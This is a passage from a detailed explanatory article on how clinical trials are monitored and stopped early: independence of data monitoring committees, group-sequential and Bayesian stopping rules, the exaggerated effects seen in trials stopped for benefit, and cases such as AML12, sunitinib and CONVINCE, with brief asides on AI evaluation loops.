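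The most obvious objection is that the sponsor, sometimes with a steering committee, appoints and pays the members. Some critics want an independent public body to choose them. Ellenberg doubts that one organisation could find suitable experts for every industry trial, and suggests that the FDA or a central ethics board could review a sponsor's choices and reject members with conflicts. Either option would take considerable resources. The safeguards currently depend heavily on the sponsor's screening, which can miss or tolerate a conflict, as the Vioxx case shows.

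Committee members can remain dependent on the sponsor after they are appointed. A drug company will often promise to cover members if they are sued over a trial, but its lawyers, whose first duty is to the company, may then handle the defence. Ellenberg would prefer members to buy their own insurance and receive fees that reflect the cost, but insurers have too little information about past cases to price it easily.

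A sponsor with no profit motive can still compromise a committee's independence. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of the NIH, sponsored the Women's Health Initiative, which included large trials of hormone therapy. According to Ellenberg, the institute's representatives saw the interim data and took full part in the monitoring sessions. The institute would not let the committee discuss its recommendations without them, and at times it pressed for particular recommendations. Many outside experts rely on the NIH for research money and may hesitate to insist on advice that its staff dislike. The institute later allowed committees to meet without its staff, and another NIH institute barred staff with a scientific role in a study from monitoring that study's interim results.

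### When a trial needs a committee

US regulations require a DMC only when researchers study emergency treatment without first obtaining consent from all the patients. In other trials, the sponsor decides whether to have one. The FDA strongly recommends a committee when participants risk death or serious illness from their disease or the treatment. It also sees more reason for one when doctors have little experience in the field or when participants are especially vulnerable.

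The kind of harm also affects who should review it. Some reactions, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a rare and severe skin reaction, are so distinctive that a single case points to the drug, and the sponsor's own safety staff may be able to recognise them. A heart attack in an older patient is much weaker evidence, because some patients would have had one anyway. Only a comparison of the trial's arms can show whether the drug is causing more heart attacks, and the FDA says that a DMC or another independent group should review the figures in such cases.

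A committee is impractical when the trial will be over before the committee's advice can make a difference, which can happen if patients enrol quickly and researchers follow them only briefly. Many AI loops run for minutes or hours, which is too short for a committee of people. For short trials that still need independent oversight, the FDA suggests building in pauses, for instance before doctors raise the dose, or appointing an independent monitor who can review the data quickly.

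## Why do repeated checks need stricter stopping boundaries?

Even a committee with no stake in a trial can mistake luck for benefit, and every meeting gives it another opportunity. Suppose a company tests a drug that does nothing. By convention, researchers call a difference between the two arms significant at the 5 percent level if chance alone would produce one at least that large, in either direction, in no more than 5 percent of trials. With a single test at the end, the useless drug has a 5 percent chance of appearing to make a difference. If the committee instead applies the same test at every look and stops at the first significant result, the drug gets several chances to pass. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gave the resulting error rates, shown here beside the rates that fully independent tests would produce:

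| Number of looks | False positive rate | Rate if the looks were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |

The true rates are lower than they would be for independent tests because the looks overlap. If the committee looks after 100 patients and again after 200, the second analysis includes the first 100 patients, so a chance result among them still affects it. The correlation between the two results is √(100/200), or 0.71, so the second look adds about 3 percentage points to the false positive rate, where an independent test would add nearly 5. The rate keeps rising with more looks, reaching 53 percent at 1,000, and with unlimited looks a false positive is certain.

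Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial in which the true success rate was 30 percent in both arms. A committee using the 5 percent level would have stopped it a fifth of the way through. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment does nothing, was also below that level at 143 patients per arm, about 41 percent of the planned number. One arm then had 45 successes and the other 29, giving a p-value of 0.042. At the end the arms still differed by 16 successes, but with so many more patients, the p-value was 0.212.

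Investigators in the 1970s routinely ran this risk. Pocock described a survey of 40 cancer trials; in 33 of them, investigators had analysed the results while the trial was still running. Of the 38 investigators who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. Pocock calculated his error rates assuming that the drug stays the same between looks, but an AI agent's work changes with each revision.

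### Setting a boundary

The usual remedy is a group-sequential design, in which the committee checks the data after each successive group of patients and compares the result with a stopping boundary. At check k, the statistician calculates Zₖ by dividing the observed difference between the arms by its standard error, a measure of how much such differences vary by chance. If the drug does nothing, Zₖ follows the standard bell curve and has a 5 percent chance of falling above 1.96 or below −1.96.

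Suppose there are K equally spaced looks, each with its own threshold cₖ. The trial stops at the first look where Zₖ reaches cₖ in either direction. For a useless drug, the correlation between the results at an earlier look j and a later look k is √(j/k), so a computer can work out how often the whole sequence would cross the boundary somewhere. The designer chooses the thresholds so that

P(Zₖ ≥ cₖ or Zₖ ≤ −cₖ at one or more looks, if the drug does nothing) = α,

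where α is the overall false positive rate, here 5 percent.

Stallard, Todd and colleagues (2020) point out in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* that this condition does not determine the thresholds. Five looks give five unknown thresholds and one equation, so a designer who makes an early threshold easier to reach must make a later one harder. Three well-known rules determine the thresholds by fixing the shape of the boundary.

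Pocock's rule uses the same threshold at every look. With five looks, a threshold of 1.96 gives a false positive rate of 14 percent, and raising it to 2.41 lowers the rate to 5 percent. Each look then requires a p-value below 0.0158 instead of 0.05. With ten looks, the cutoff is about 0.01.

O'Brien and Fleming held a different quantity constant. The running total of the evidence after k groups is proportional to Zₖ√k, and under their rule the trial stops when that total reaches a fixed height. In terms of Z, the threshold is

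cₖ = C × √(K/k).

For five looks, C is 2.04, so the threshold falls from 2.04 × √5, or 4.56, at the first look to 2.04 at the last. To stop the trial at the first look, one group of patients has to supply as much evidence as the rule would require from all five groups together, which is likely only if the effect is enormous. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives the p-value needed as 0.000005 at the first look and 0.0417 at the last.

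The Haybittle-Peto rule requires a Z of about 3 at every look except the last, where the threshold returns to about 1.96. Ineffective drugs rarely reach 3, so the early looks add few false positives. With five looks, leaving the last threshold at 1.96 makes the overall false positive rate about 5.3 percent, so strictly it should be about 1.99. Ciolino and colleagues describe a stricter version that requires a p-value below 0.001, or a Z of about 3.29, before the final look, which almost eliminates the excess. *Assessing the impact of efficacy stopping rules on the error rates* reports a simulated three-stage design in which adding this stricter threshold raised the one-sided false positive rate from 2.24 to 2.25 percent.

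### The same results under three rules

Suppose the five looks at a trial produce the invented Z values in the second column:

| Look | Observed Z | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.96 |

The trial stops at the second look under Pocock's rule and continues to the third under O'Brien and Fleming's, where the test statistic of 2.7 narrowly passes the boundary of 2.63. The company reports a success in both cases. The trial runs to the end under the Haybittle-Peto rule, where the final statistic of 1.8 falls short of the boundary and the company cannot report a success. All three rules keep the false positive rate at or very near 5 percent over many trials, but they can lead to different results in a single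 trial, so the rule has to be named in the charter before the first look.

Pocock applied his rule to a trial comparing two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth look, tumours had responded in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other, giving a Z of 2.06. That would have been significant if the data had been tested only once, but it was below his threshold of 2.41, and Pocock judged the result "interesting but inconclusive". The same Z value would just have passed O'Brien and Fleming's final threshold of 2.04.

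The rules differ in when they use up the permitted error. By Stallard and colleagues' figures, a useless drug has a 2.8 percent chance of crossing Pocock's boundary by the second of five looks, but only about a 0.1 percent chance of crossing O'Brien and Fleming's. Pocock's rule makes early stopping easier but the final test harder, so a trial needs more patients to keep the same power, its probability of detecting a drug that works. An example in *Sequential methods and trial protocols* implies that a trial with three looks under Pocock's rule has a maximum size about 15 percent above that of a single-test trial. O'Brien and Fleming's rule requires a smaller increase. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* simulated the kind of comparisons that companies use to choose between two versions of a product, and found that one interim look under this rule raised the maximum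 sample by 0.4 to 3.8 percent.

For most large trials, O'Brien and Fleming's rule seems the better default. An early analysis includes few patients and short follow-up, and ICH wants results to be highly persuasive before a trial stops for benefit. Pocock's rule makes more sense when a few months' delay would be very harmful and the committee already knows a good deal about the drug's safety.

### Changing the schedule of looks

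Committees meet when their members are free and the data are ready, so equally spaced looks are hard to guarantee. Lan and DeMets solved this with an **alpha-spending function**, A(t), which the designer chooses before the trial starts. It sets how much of the 5 percent false positive rate the trial may have used by the time it has collected a fraction t of its planned information. Information is roughly the number of patients in many trials, and the number of deaths in trials that measure survival. The function starts at zero and reaches α, the full 5 percent, when t is 1. At each look the statistician calculates t, then sets the threshold so that a useless drug's chance of having crossed a threshold at this look or an earlier one equals A(t).

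The simplest function is a straight line, A(t) = αt. If the first look comes 40 percent of the way through, the budget so far is 2 percent and the threshold is a Z of 2.33. If a delay pushes that look to the halfway point, the budget is 2.5 percent and the threshold drops to 2.24. The statistician then calculates the later thresholds from the looks that have actually happened, so the total is still 5 percent.

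Other functions imitate the older rules. For Pocock's, Lan and DeMets used

A(t) = α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t).

An approximation to O'Brien and Fleming's, with α at 5 percent, is

A(t) = 2 × (1 − Φ(1.96/√t)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. Halfway through a trial, the first function has used 3.1 percent and the second only 0.6 percent.

Ciolino and colleagues describe how a Brazilian trial of mechanical clot removal after stroke used the spending approach. The investigators planned looks at the data when 25, 50 and 75 percent of patients had completed follow-up, with one-sided p-value thresholds that rose from 0.0125 at the first look to 0.0248 at the end. At the first look the p-value was 0.004, and they stopped enrolling.

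Under this method, the committee still can't base the timing of a look on the results. Stallard and colleagues state that the amount of information at each look must be independent of the treatment effects observed so far. Suppose a committee needs a Z of 2.24, sees 2.2, and decides to meet again in four weeks instead of six months. Either schedule would have been valid if the committee had chosen it beforehand. But a committee that chooses after a near miss can favour whichever schedule is more likely to let a drug that has merely been lucky cross the boundary, and the calculation for either schedule alone doesn't account for that choice. A sponsor that has seen no results by arm can safely move a meeting, but the committee has seen them and must be much more careful.

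### Stopping when success is unlikely

Committees also stop trials that have little prospect of success. A common measure is **conditional power**, the probability that the trial will end with a significant result, given the data so far and some assumption about the patients still to come. Let t be the fraction of information collected, Z the current result, and m the final Z that the trial would produce on average if the assumption were true from the start. With a final threshold of 1.96,

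conditional power = Φ((Z√t + m(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t)).

The term Z√t is what the existing data contribute to the final result, and m(1 − t) is what the remaining patients should add.

Conditional power depends heavily on the effect assumed for the remaining patients. Suppose a trial has 90 percent power, so its designers expected a final Z of about 3.24, but halfway through Z is only 0.5. If the remaining patients show the effect the designers hoped for, conditional power is 51 percent. If they follow the trend so far, it is 4 percent, and if the drug does nothing, it is 1 percent. According to Ciolino and colleagues, trials typically count as futile when conditional power is below 10 to 20 percent. The same halfway data therefore justify either continuing or stopping, depending on the assumption.

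The original assumption is not neutral because it comes from the party that wanted to run the trial, and the current trend can be badly misleading when few patients have finished. A related measure, predictive power, avoids choosing a single effect size by averaging conditional power over the effects that remain plausible given the data and earlier beliefs. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* describes another approach, which sets futility boundaries with a beta-spending function. This works like alpha spending, but the budget is for false negatives, which means missing a drug that works.

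Stopping a trial for futility cannot produce a false positive, because no one then claims a benefit. But careless checks for futility can end trials of good drugs. In the A/B-testing simulations, stopping for futility without a proper boundary pushed the false positive rate below its 5 percent target but also left power far below the intended 80 percent.

Futility rules may be binding or non-binding. Some trials of useless drugs look bad halfway and then succeed by luck. A futility rule stops many of these trials early, which lowers the false positive rate and lets the designer make the threshold for benefit slightly easier to meet. If the designer does this, the futility rule is **binding**, and the false positive rate can rise above 5 percent if the committee ignores the rule even once because other evidence looks promising. Under a **non-binding** rule, the designer calculates the threshold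 for benefit as if no futility stop could happen, so the committee can overrule a futility signal without raising the false positive rate above 5 percent.

ICH recommends non-binding rules because a committee usually has to consider safety and secondary outcomes as well, and no formula covers them all. SHINE, a trial of intensive glucose control after stroke, had a non-binding rule that the committee should consider stopping if the p-value was 0.293 or higher at the fourth interim analysis, planned for about 1,100 patients. The trial stopped for futility with 1,151 of its 1,400 planned patients enrolled. Recovery was favourable in 20.5 percent of those on intensive control and 21.6 percent of those on standard control.

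### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Some methods let researchers check the results after each patient and stop at any point, even because of those results. These methods developed from the sequential test that Abraham Wald described in 1945 and manufacturers used for wartime quality control. Wald's test had no fixed maximum length, and *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests this may be why few clinical trials adopted it.

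The modern versions use **e-values**. An e-value is a number calculated from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the drug does nothing. It behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the drug works. Suppose researchers pair each patient on the drug with one on placebo and record which does better. The gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.4 when the patient on the drug does better and by 0.6 when the patient on placebo does. If the drug is useless, each happens half the time. Since 1.4 and 0.6 average to 1, the gambler makes no profit on average.

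Under Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939, the probability that such a gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α. For a 5 percent error rate, the target is 20 dollars. A gambler who quits on reaching 20 dollars is still playing a fair game, so the average wealth cannot exceed the starting one dollar. If more than one gambler in twenty reached 20 dollars, the average would exceed one dollar. The limit holds however long the betting goes on, so researchers can extend a trial because it nearly succeeded, which alpha spending forbids. They still have to fix each bet before they see the outcome it concerns.

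This freedom reduces power. In the example, the drug needs nine straight wins to bring the wealth above 20 dollars. A one-sided 5 percent test planned in advance for exactly five pairs needs only five wins, which a useless drug achieves about 3 percent of the time. The loss is similar for bell-curve data. One common method spreads its bets over a bell curve of possible effects, and its threshold never falls below a Z of about 3.04, however well the researchers tune it. A trial with a 90 percent chance of passing 1.96 at its planned end has only a 58 percent chance of being above 3.04 at that point, though the possibility of crossing earlier raises its overall chance slightly. Researchers can recover the lost power by continuing the trial with more patients.

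A committee that meets five times on a rough timetable would be accepting the drawbacks of these methods for flexibility it hardly needs. The methods are more attractive in settings such as online product tests, where staff can check live results at any hour and nobody can reliably count how often they do.

### The Bayesian reply

Many Bayesian statisticians reject the idea that the number of looks should change what the data mean. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which expresses how plausible each possible effect was before the trial, and updates it with the data to give a posterior distribution. Write θ for the drug's true effect. Then

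P(θ given the data and the stop) ∝ P(θ) × P(data given θ) × P(stop given the data),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The committee sees the data but not θ, so the last factor is the same for every possible value of θ and cancels out. If two trials produce identical results, they support identical conclusions, even if one committee planned a single look and the other looked every day. There is something attractive in this. It does seem odd that a patient's recovery should count for less because of what a committee would have done had the patient not recovered.

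The cancellation requires that the decision to stop depend only on data in the analysis. If a sponsor ended a trial because of results from another study and then left that study out of the analysis, the last factor would carry information about θ.

The reliability of the posterior also depends on the prior. If the prior matches the real mix of good and bad drugs, then among trials that stop when the posterior probability of benefit reaches 95 percent, at least 95 percent will involve drugs that work, however often the committees looked. If the prior is too favourable, frequent looks make a trial more likely to stop because of that error. With a flat prior, which treats all effects as equally plausible, stopping at a posterior probability of 97.5 percent is the same as stopping when Z reaches 1.96 in the drug's favour. If the drug is useless, the false positive rate therefore grows with the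 number of looks, just as it does in ordinary testing.

The Bayesian asks how likely this drug is to work given these data, while the frequentist asks how often a procedure would approve useless drugs. A regulator has good reason to care about how often that happens, because it judges many applications from companies whose priors it may not share. In *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, Peto, Pike and colleagues (1976) thought it proper for readers to combine a p-value with their prior opinions, and noted that a result at 0.05 would leave a sceptic almost as sceptical as before. But they said that published reports emphasize p-values more because investigators disagree about what is plausible, while people ought to be able to agree on p-values.

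Stallard and colleagues show that if the prior describes the difference between treatments directly, every Bayesian boundary of the usual kind matches some group-sequential boundary, and vice versa. With a flat prior and five looks, requiring a 99.2 percent posterior probability of benefit at each look reproduces Pocock's rule. Reproducing O'Brien and Fleming's rule with a constant threshold requires a prior that leans towards harm and carries twice as much information as the entire trial. Stallard and colleagues find it hard to imagine anyone running a trial with such a belief, and conclude that the design needs careful thought. This is a fair warning against treating O'Brien and Fleming's rule as a statement of belief about the drug, but a less persuasive objection to using it, because stopping early also loses information about safety, which a prior about benefit does not represent.

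The match no longer holds when researchers set separate priors for the drug and the control. The false positive rate then depends on how the control patients fare. Stallard and colleagues cite a trial of secukinumab for Crohn's disease with a calculated rate of 1.2 percent, but that figure is correct only if patients on placebo respond as the researchers expected.

Bayesian stopping is also used outside medicine. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, ends AI evaluations once the estimates are precise enough. In trials meant to support a drug's approval, though, the Bayesian argument has not replaced control of false positives. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* treats the false positive rate across all looks as the primary concern in designing a sequential trial. Under ICH's draft, Bayesian designs are also expected to limit false positives,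 although ICH's members have not yet fully agreed on that section.

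## What goes wrong when a trial stops early because it looks successful?

A stopping boundary limits how often a useless drug passes, but a trial that stops early because its results look good will still usually overestimate the drug's benefit.

Suppose a drug works modestly. If researchers ran the same trial many times, Z at the halfway look would average 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1. The boundary at that look is 2.8, about what O'Brien and Fleming's rule requires halfway through a trial with two looks. A trial crosses it only if luck adds at least 1.3 to the result, which happens about 10 percent of the time. Among the trials that cross, the average Z is

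1.5 + φ(1.3) / (1 − Φ(1.3)) = 1.5 + 0.171 / 0.097 ≈ 3.3,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ, as before, is the area under it to the left of a value. At a given look the estimated benefit is proportional to Z, so these trials report more than twice the true benefit. Nobody has made a mistake in any of them.

The exaggeration shrinks when the drug is strong enough to cross without much luck:

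| True average Z at halfway | Trials that cross 2.8 | Average Z in those trials | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 3.3 | 2.2 times |
| 2.3 | 31% | 3.4 | 1.5 times |
| 4.0 | 88% | 4.2 | 1.1 times |

The timing of the look matters too. In a trial with five looks and 90 percent power, the observed benefit must be about three times what the designers planned for to cross O'Brien and Fleming's boundary at the first look. At the fourth look, about four-fifths of the planned benefit is enough. A strict early boundary therefore makes early stops rare, but any trial that does stop at the first look will show a benefit far larger than planned.

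An AI loop that ends the first time a noisy score passes a threshold favors lucky scores in the same way. The score that ended the loop will tend to overstate the quality of the work, and a fresh evaluation of the final version would give a less biased estimate.

### What reviewers found in published trials

Montori, Devereaux and colleagues (2005), in *Randomized Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, searched for trials of any treatment that had stopped early because the results favoured it, and found 143. The median trial had stopped after only 66 patients had suffered the event that drove the decision, such as a death or a heart attack. The median risk ratio was 0.53, meaning treated patients suffered the event about half as often as the comparison group. Few treatments turn out to be that good after thorough study. Trials with fewer events reported larger effects, and no trial with more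 than 195 events had a risk ratio below 0.50.

One of the 143 trials tested whether patients should take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, for longer after a hip replacement. It stopped at a third of its planned size. By then, 1 of 184 patients on the longer course had suffered a clot, compared with 9 of 176 on the shorter one, a risk ratio of 0.11. When Montori and colleagues adjusted the result for the interim analysis and the early stop, the risk ratio rose to 0.29 and the p-value rose from 0.03 to 0.24. The trial's investigators had not published an adjusted result.

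This was typical of the 143 reports, 94 percent of which omitted at least one of four facts: the planned sample size, the interim analysis at which the trial stopped, whether a stopping rule informed the decision, and an estimate adjusted for stopping early. The adjusted estimate was the most common omission, but even without counting it, 53 percent of the reports lacked at least one of the other three facts, so readers could not reconstruct how the decision to stop was made.

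The decisions to stop did not always follow the kind of boundaries described in the previous section. Results had crossed a boundary in 90 of the trials, but in 46 there was no boundary or it played no part. One trial stopped even though its monitoring committee had recommended continuing. Montori and colleagues point out that almost everyone involved has some reason to stop when a result is striking. Investigators and journals gain publicity, funders save money, and the committee wants to offer the better treatment to the patients who are not getting it.

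An effect that looks too large may still be real, so the review could not show how much the trials exaggerated. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) estimated this by comparing 91 trials that had stopped early with 424 that had not, matched across 63 medical questions. On average, the relative risk in the trials that stopped early was 0.71 times that in the others. If the trials that ran on found that a drug cut the risk by 20 percent, the trials that stopped early would typically report a cut of 43 percent. On 39 of the 63 questions, the trials that ran on showed no significant benefit when pooled.

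The number of events again made the biggest difference. The ratio was 0.37 for stopped trials with fewer than 200 events, 0.65 for those with 200 to 500, and 0.88 for those with more. Trials with a formal stopping rule seemed to exaggerate less, but the difference was no longer significant once Bassler and colleagues adjusted for the number of events. This fits the arithmetic above, since a stopping boundary controls false positives but does not correct the estimate.

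### The statisticians' objections

Several statisticians thought it was unsound to compare trials that stopped early with those that didn't. Trials stop early because their results are good, so the stopped trials will have better results than the rest even if every drug is identical. In *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010) likened the comparison to running a clinical trial, moving the patients who did well into the treatment group afterwards, and announcing that the treatment works. Goodman, Berry and Wittes added that the bias of a procedure must be measured across all the trials that use it, including those that continue, and that the bias measured this way is negligible.

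In the worked example, the 10 percent of trials that cross the boundary report 2.2 times the true benefit. The 90 percent that continue understate the benefit by about 6 percent, because they had slightly worse luck than average in their first half. The average estimate across all the trials is only about 6 percent too high. The comparison group is therefore slightly skewed, but nearly all of the gap comes from exaggeration in the trials that stopped. Only 13 percent of the 424 comparison trials reported a planned stopping rule, which limits how many could have continued because they had not crossed a stopping boundary.

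Both sides are right, but about different questions. Someone who pools every trial of a drug can include the trials that stopped early without much harm. But a doctor who has only one trial to go on, and knows that it stopped early, is reading a result that luck probably helped to select. In their reply to the letters, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori noted that their critics all accepted this. They also pointed to a second comparison, between the stopped trials and all trials, including the stopped ones. That ratio was 0.85, so the average exaggeration probably lies between this figure and the first one.

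Korn, Freidlin and Mooney, of the US National Cancer Institute, objected more specifically to how Bassler and colleagues had matched a trial of trastuzumab in patients whose breast tumours had been surgically removed. Two of the three trials matched with it had studied cancer that had already spread, where a smaller effect would be expected. The third, the only comparable trial, had found a benefit at least as large as the trial that stopped early. This criticism of the pairing is fair, but it cannot explain the overall result, because the ratio was no closer to 1 on the questions where the trials were most closely matched.

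Korn and colleagues also described a small trial that was right to stop early. It added radiotherapy to chemotherapy for cancer of the oesophagus and stopped randomising after 90 patients. Five years later, 26 percent of those who received both treatments were alive, compared with none of those who received chemotherapy alone, so randomising more patients to get a more precise estimate would have led to more deaths.

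In the last of the letters, Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming granted that trials stopped early tend to overestimate the treatment's effect, but thought the solution was to adjust the estimate, using methods that had existed for decades. That seems the best answer in principle, but only 14 of the 143 trials that Montori and colleagues reviewed had reported any adjustment.

### A committee that did not believe its results

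In the 1990s, the UK Medical Research Council ran a trial called AML12, which compared five courses of chemotherapy with four in acute myeloid leukaemia. Wheatley and Clayton (2003), in *Be sceptical about unexpected large apparent treatment effects*, describe what its monitoring committee saw. A hazard ratio compares the rate of deaths in two groups, and a value below 1 here favours the fifth course:

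| Analysis | Patients | Hazard ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review, 1998 | 340 | 0.47 | 0.003 |
| Second review, 1998 | 480 | 0.55 | 0.002 |
| Preliminary final results | 1,078 | 1.09 | 0.4 |

A p-value of 0.002 corresponds to a Z of about 3.1, which would have crossed Pocock's boundary or a Haybittle-Peto threshold of 3, but not the stricter version, which requires a p-value below 0.001. The committee let the trial continue because nobody familiar with leukaemia would expect one extra course of chemotherapy to halve the death rate. By the end of the trial, the benefit had disappeared. If the committee had stopped the trial in 1998, doctors might have given later patients a toxic fifth course that didn't help them.

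Wheatley and Clayton found no difference between the early and late patients that could explain the reversal, and put it down to chance. Rough arithmetic from their published figures suggests that chance must have distorted both the early and the later results. If the evidence gathered after the second review had shown no difference between the treatments, the final hazard ratio would still have been about 0.8. It was 1.09, so the later evidence must have favoured four courses by a wide margin.

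Other committees have also continued trials despite promising early results. Kleist, in Applied Clinical Trials, describes a trial of tifacogin, a drug for severe sepsis, in which an interim analysis of 722 patients showed survival 10 percentage points higher on the drug. The committee recommended continuing, and among the full 1,754 patients the drug had no effect on mortality. In CHARM, a programme of three heart failure trials, the results met the agreed criterion for stopping when candesartan appeared to cut mortality by 24 percent. The trials went on, and the final reduction was 9 percent. Candesartan did help, but stopping at the interim analysis would have produced an estimate of its benefit more than twice as large as the final one.

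### Two trials of interferon

Later trials sometimes disappoint for reasons besides chance. In the 1990s, two large trials tested interferon beta-1b against placebo in secondary progressive multiple sclerosis, the phase in which disability steadily builds up. The European trial stopped early on the advice of its independent committee. *Interferon beta-1b in secondary progressive MS* (Panitch, Miller and colleagues, 2004) reported the other trial, from the United States and Canada.

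| | European trial | North American trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 718 | 939 |
| End of the trial | Stopped at a planned interim analysis, with about 85% of the expected information | Continued until patients' final visits |
| How long worsening had to last to count | 3 months | 6 months |
| Effect on worsening disability | Significant delay (p = 0.0008) | No significant difference |
| Effect on relapses | Fewer | Fewer |

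Lucky timing should not have inflated the European trial's estimate much, unlike the estimate in AML12, because the European trial stopped late and its p-value was far below the 0.0133 that its interim boundary required. Only the second trial gave researchers a reason to ask which patients the drug helps. Kappos, Weinshenker and colleagues (2004), in *Interferon beta-1b in secondary progressive MS: A combined analysis of the two trials*, found that the European patients were at an earlier stage and had more active disease. Pooling both trials gave a reduction of about 20 percent in the risk of lasting deterioration. The reduction was 30 to 40 percent among patients who had recently relapsed or worsened markedly. Kappos and colleagues chose these analyses after seeing both results, so this explanation for the difference between the trials is plausible but unproven.

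The North American committee also showed how to end a trial without revealing its result. Mary Welch reported in BioWorld that the committee concluded late in the trial that the main outcome was unlikely to change much. It recommended offering interferon to every patient but keeping the results sealed until all the patients had made their final visits. When an executive of Berlex, the company running the trial, asked the chairman whether the news was good or bad, "he said he wasn't saying." Berlex had already applied for approval based on the European trial, so an early leak could have affected a decision worth a great deal to the company.

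### Pfizer's sunitinib trial

The committee for Pfizer's trial of sunitinib did the opposite of AML12's committee and recommended stopping before the trial had reached any boundary. The trial compared the drug with placebo in pancreatic neuroendocrine tumours, a rare cancer. The plan was to enrol 340 patients and do the final analysis after 260 events, each a death or a worsening of the disease, with one interim analysis after 130. Pfizer added an independent monitoring committee about eight months after recruitment began. In February 2009, at its third meeting, when 73 events had occurred, the committee recommended closing the trial, and Pfizer agreed.

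The committee had a serious reason for stopping the trial early. Raymond, Dahan and colleagues (2011) report in *Sunitinib malate for the treatment of pancreatic neuroendocrine tumors* that it had seen more deaths and serious adverse events on placebo, and that patients on sunitinib went longer without their disease worsening. The median was 11.4 months on sunitinib and 5.5 months on placebo.

In *FDA Approval Summary*, FDA reviewers Blumenthal, Cortazar and colleagues (2012) call the likely overestimate of the drug's effect the central issue in the application. The committee had looked at efficacy several times without a plan and stopped the trial after few events. Judging when a tumour has grown is also partly a matter of opinion. When the FDA reviewed the raw tumour measurements and case report forms, the gap between the groups fell from 5.9 months to 4.8, but independent radiologists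 who re-read the scans for Pfizer put it at 6.8. The trial could no longer show whether sunitinib prolonged life, because 69 percent of the placebo patients switched to the drug.

The chairman of the FDA's panel of cancer advisers was harsher. He said the stop may have helped the patients on placebo but did a disservice to everyone else with the disease, according to Pink Sheet's *ODAC Chairman Rebukes Pfizer, Data Monitoring Committee Over Sutent Trial Conduct* (2011). He also complained that early looks make it harder for panels like his to judge how robust a result is, BioWorld reports. The panel still voted eight to two that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks, and the FDA approved it in May 2011, partly because the cancer is rare and patients had few alternatives. The regulators were therefore objecting to the loss of knowledge about a drug they thought worked.

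### A boundary permits a stop

These committees were independent, but they were not equally cautious. The AML12 committee continued its trial when many stopping boundaries would have allowed it to stop, while the sunitinib committee stopped its trial before the planned interim analysis. Stopping for benefit without crossing a boundary can raise the false positive rate, but continuing after crossing one cannot, because a useless drug then has to pass another test. It therefore makes sense to require the evidence to cross the boundary before anyone may stop a trial for benefit, and to leave the committee free to continue after that.

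Wheatley and Clayton go further and reject fixed rules based on a p-value, because a committee must also ask whether the effect is medically plausible. This is in tension with Ellenberg's advice that a committee which doubts large effects should ask for stricter criteria before the trial begins. The charter can address much of that doubt in advance. Bassler and colleagues recommend requiring a large number of events before a trial may stop, which would have ruled out the sunitinib decision without any debate in the closed session. But no charter can anticipate every implausible result, and AML12 is a good reason to keep some discretion.

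Using that discretion to continue can keep patients on the worse treatment when the early result is true. In ASCOT, a trial of blood pressure drugs, the monitoring committee told the investigators in October 2003 that they could stop, because more patients were dying on atenolol than on amlodipine. The investigators thought the difference might even out and carried on. Kleist reports that by December 2004 mortality was 24 percent higher on atenolol, and the investigators stopped the trial at once. One of them, who had strongly favoured continuing, later asked whether anyone would want to defend in court running a trial for another two years after seeing those death rates.

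## What happened when sponsors stopped trials for their own reasons?

In 2000 the sponsor of CONVINCE, a large trial of a blood pressure drug, ended it two years early without knowing which treatment was ahead. The drug was a slow-release form of verapamil, which G.D. Searle sold as Covera. Verapamil is a calcium channel blocker, and older, short-acting drugs of that class were suspected of causing cancer and heart problems. According to the Associated Press, researchers devised the trial in response and then asked Searle to pay for it.

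*Principal Results of the Controlled Onset Verapamil Investigation of Cardiovascular End Points* (Black, Elliott and colleagues, 2003) reports on a trial that 16,602 people joined at 661 centres in 15 countries between 1996 and 1998. About half received verapamil, and the rest received atenolol or hydrochlorothiazide, two standard treatments. The main outcome was a patient's first stroke, heart attack or death from cardiovascular disease.

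### A third of the planned evidence

The investigators wanted to show that verapamil was equivalent to the standard drugs. That takes more than failing to find a difference, since a very small trial will usually fail to find one. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Controlled ONset Verapamil INvestigation of Cardiovascular Endpoints Trial*, they decided in advance that the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the hazard ratio, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, had to lie between 0.86 and 1.16. Intervals narrow as events accumulate, so they planned to follow patients for five years. Their target was 2,246 events, as Wellbery (2003) notes in *COER Verapamil Is Ineffective in Preventing CV Disease*.

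In April 2000 the drug company Pharmacia acquired Searle. The trial closed at the end of that year, after the company had spent about $50 million on it. Henry Black, the lead investigator, said the company cited "commercial reasons" and did not elaborate. Black told HealthDay (2003) that, "as far as we know", the decision had a lot to do with the merger, so the link is an inference.

By then 364 patients on verapamil and 365 on the standard drugs had suffered an event. The hazard ratio was 1.02, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.18. The upper end was just above the permitted limit of 1.16, so the investigators could not claim equivalence.

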